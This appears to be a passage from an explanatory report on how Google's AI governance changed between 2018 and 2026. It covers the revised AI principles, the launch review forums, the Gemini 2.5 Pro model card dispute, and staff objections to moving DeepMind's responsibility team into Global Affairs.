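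Under the 2018 principles, a reviewer could rule out a project as a weapon or a prohibited form of surveillance, whatever its likely benefits. The revision removed those bans. Weapons and surveillance projects are now subject only to the general test, almost unchanged from 2018, that the likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

The new principles leave more to reviewers' judgment because they contain fewer fixed rules. In 2024, an employee who objected to a weapons project could cite a published ban. In 2026, an objector had to argue that the project's risks were too great, possibly against executives who valued the contract. The new principles still mention international law and human rights, so a reviewer could raise both in overseeing a project, but neither would automatically rule it out.

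Google kept more specific rules elsewhere, and the 2025 report lists content policies, a prohibited-use policy and a framework for dangerous capabilities in advanced models. These mostly govern what a model produces and how people use it, so they are less useful for deciding which projects Google should accept. Neither the report nor the post connects the revision to the end of RESIN as a separate team.

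### Who reviews AI launches now?

According to the 2025 report, launch requirements depend on the product. For example, an application that generates audio or video must include a reliable way to mark its output as AI-made, and an application for minors may need parental supervision. A risk assessment before launch identifies the applications that need special testing. Executives with expertise in responsible AI then review the test results, safeguards and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch. Trust and Safety supplies much of the knowledge behind the safeguards.

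A year later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) was more specific about who decides:

- Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models.
- "Centralized expert risk reviews" cover the applications built on those models, along with forums for particular kinds of application.
- The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

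The central expert reviews most closely match RESIN's old job, and Google says the AI Principles guide its launch reviews. It does not say which department runs them or whether any former RESIN staff take part. Its description of these forums also leaves out the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executive group that once settled RESIN's hardest cases.

Google has also stopped giving a total for AI Principles reviews in its AI governance reports. It reported more than 500 for 2023. The 2025 report's summary of results lists more than 300 research papers and $120 million for AI education, but gives no total for reviews. Google does still give totals for exercises by its Content Adversarial Red Team, which had completed more than 150 by early 2025 and more than 350 in 2025 alone.

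Those figures suggest that Google was testing much more, as Pichai had promised in April 2024. But they cannot replace the old count. Red-team testing can show whether a product will produce hate speech, but someone still has to decide whether Google should offer it at all.

*Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), the post that introduced the second report, had one author from each of the two main centres of this work. Laurie Richardson ran Trust and Safety, and Helen King was vice president of responsibility at Google DeepMind.

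### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google said in its 2025 report that it published model cards, which summarise a model's purpose, limits and safety tests, for its most capable models. Within two months, it had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw this as a breach of commitments Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

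Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental. She said the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when it made the model generally available. Google published a short model card in mid-April, but some AI policy specialists found it had too little detail to judge the risks. Google later gave more detail on its safety tests. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its summit pledge.

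Gennai had used a similar argument in 2023, when she said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to rule on whether it should launch. One case concerned a duty inside the company and the other a duty to the public, but in both Google applied a lighter standard to a product that many people could already use. None of the critics blamed the 2024 split, and Google DeepMind, which built the model, had its own reviewers.

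Google did better with its next major model. It published a report on severe risks alongside Gemini 3 in late 2025, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and commissioned assessments from outside testers such as Apollo Research.

### The transfer of Google DeepMind's responsibility team

In August 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development and app, reporting to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told employees about these changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which did not mention the responsibility team. Pichai wrote that the laboratory had to "continue to move fast".

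Later that month, Erin Woo reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google would move about 90 people from Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team to Global Affairs. Woo had seen an internal email and discussions on a staff message board. As in 2024, most of what the public knows comes from one news report, which other outlets summarised. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September.

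#### What the team did

The team tested whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, according to Blueprint for Free Speech.

Google DeepMind's work on the weapons tests included engineering as well as writing reports. It advertised for a *Research Engineer, Responsibility (CBRN)* to build and maintain the tests, the safeguards and the software that runs both. It described the tests and safeguards as crucial to the people who decide whether a release is safe.

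These decisions depend on thresholds that Google calls Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when its abilities could pose a severe risk without safeguards, for instance by seriously helping someone plan a biological attack. King told Axios in July 2026 that Google would not launch a model that was reaching such a level without appropriate safeguards. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), she said no model had reached the threshold so far, and cited tests that Google runs throughout development.

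King gave these assurances before the transfer became public, so they were not a response to the staff's objections to it. They also depend on tests that can show when a model is approaching a threshold. If the transfer made the tests worse, Google could keep King's promise and still release a dangerous model by mistake.

#### Why staff objected

Team members feared that they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers. Someone testing a finished model may not know what abilities the developers plan to add or which early results surprised them. Without that knowledge, staff said, they might not ask the right research questions. DIGITIMES also reported a worry that the team would become less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

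Their other concern was independence. The people measuring a model's dangers would work in Global Affairs, which handles Google's public policy and lobbies governments over how to regulate such models. A finding that a model could help build a weapon might strengthen the case for a law that Google opposed. Some of RESIN's members had raised a similar fear in 2022, when their team joined the division's compliance office.

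But staying in Google DeepMind would not have made the team fully independent either, because its managers there also oversaw the development of Gemini and were under pressure to release it quickly. Testers outside the laboratory might find it easier to criticise a model, as long as they could still examine it properly and take their findings to the people who approve launches. Google has not said whether the team kept direct access to the Launch Review forum.

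Staff took their objections to managers, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Some asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. The refusals may have kept together specialists who would be hard to replace. But the people who best understood the work could then avoid a move they thought would damage it only by leaving the company.

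Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It told the Journal that many of its teams worked on AI safety and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products.

An anonymous summary, Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, adds that the team would keep access to Google DeepMind's computers, and that other teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in Google DeepMind. If this is right, the transfer moved only part of Google DeepMind's safety work, and the team could still run large tests, but access to computers would not replace regular contact with developers. The summary cites no sources, so both details need confirmation.

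The team's research may already have been more restricted than its members' fears suggest. Google DeepMind tightened its publishing rules in 2025, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. It introduced a tougher internal review and delayed some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI by six months. The Financial Times, which first reported the rules, found that they made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in Google's products. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

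#### A different reason from 2024

Google's explanation in 2026 ran in nearly the opposite direction from the one it had given for moving researchers into the laboratory.

| Date | Who moved | From | To | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 90% of RESIN | Office of Compliance and Integrity | Trust and Safety | To strengthen and expand the work |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where models are built |
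| September 2026 (planned) | About 90 people | Google DeepMind | Global Affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

In April 2024, Pichai presented placing responsibility staff close to the model builders as a way to make responsibility clearer. The technology press understood the move the same way. *Google squashes AI teams together in push for fresh models* (2024) reported that the Responsible AI team would probably have a larger role earlier in development. In 2026, Google moved responsibility staff away from the model builders and stressed the staff's closeness to one another.

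Testers who work beside developers can influence a model before it is finished. Working with other reviewers instead lets them compare problems across products and avoid repeating each other's work. Google may have decided that these benefits now mattered more, perhaps because it had put Gemini into so many products. But it did not say what had gone wrong when testers worked beside developers, or how it would preserve the access that Pichai had thought important.

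The 90 people were not necessarily the ones who had moved in 2024. Google DeepMind already had responsibility staff before the researchers arrived, and no public list shows who was on the team in 2026. The transfer has a clearer connection to Trust and Safety, where RESIN went. Trust and Safety was part of Global Affairs in 2024, so if it still was in 2026, the transfer put two of Google's main groups of AI reviewers in the same division. That fits Google's stated reason, but no source describes the transfer as a continuation of the 2024 split.

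#### Since September 2026

By early December 2026, no public report had described how the transfer was working or whether the team still had the access it needed. Employees are the most likely source of this information, but some may be reluctant to share it. In November, The Washington Post reported that many staff at Google DeepMind in London had signed agreements not to disparage the company, often as a condition of employment.

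Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the agreements. It is unclear whether Google would enforce them, or legally could. One employee thought they were meant to intimidate people even if a court would not uphold them. Wilkins does not mention the transfer.
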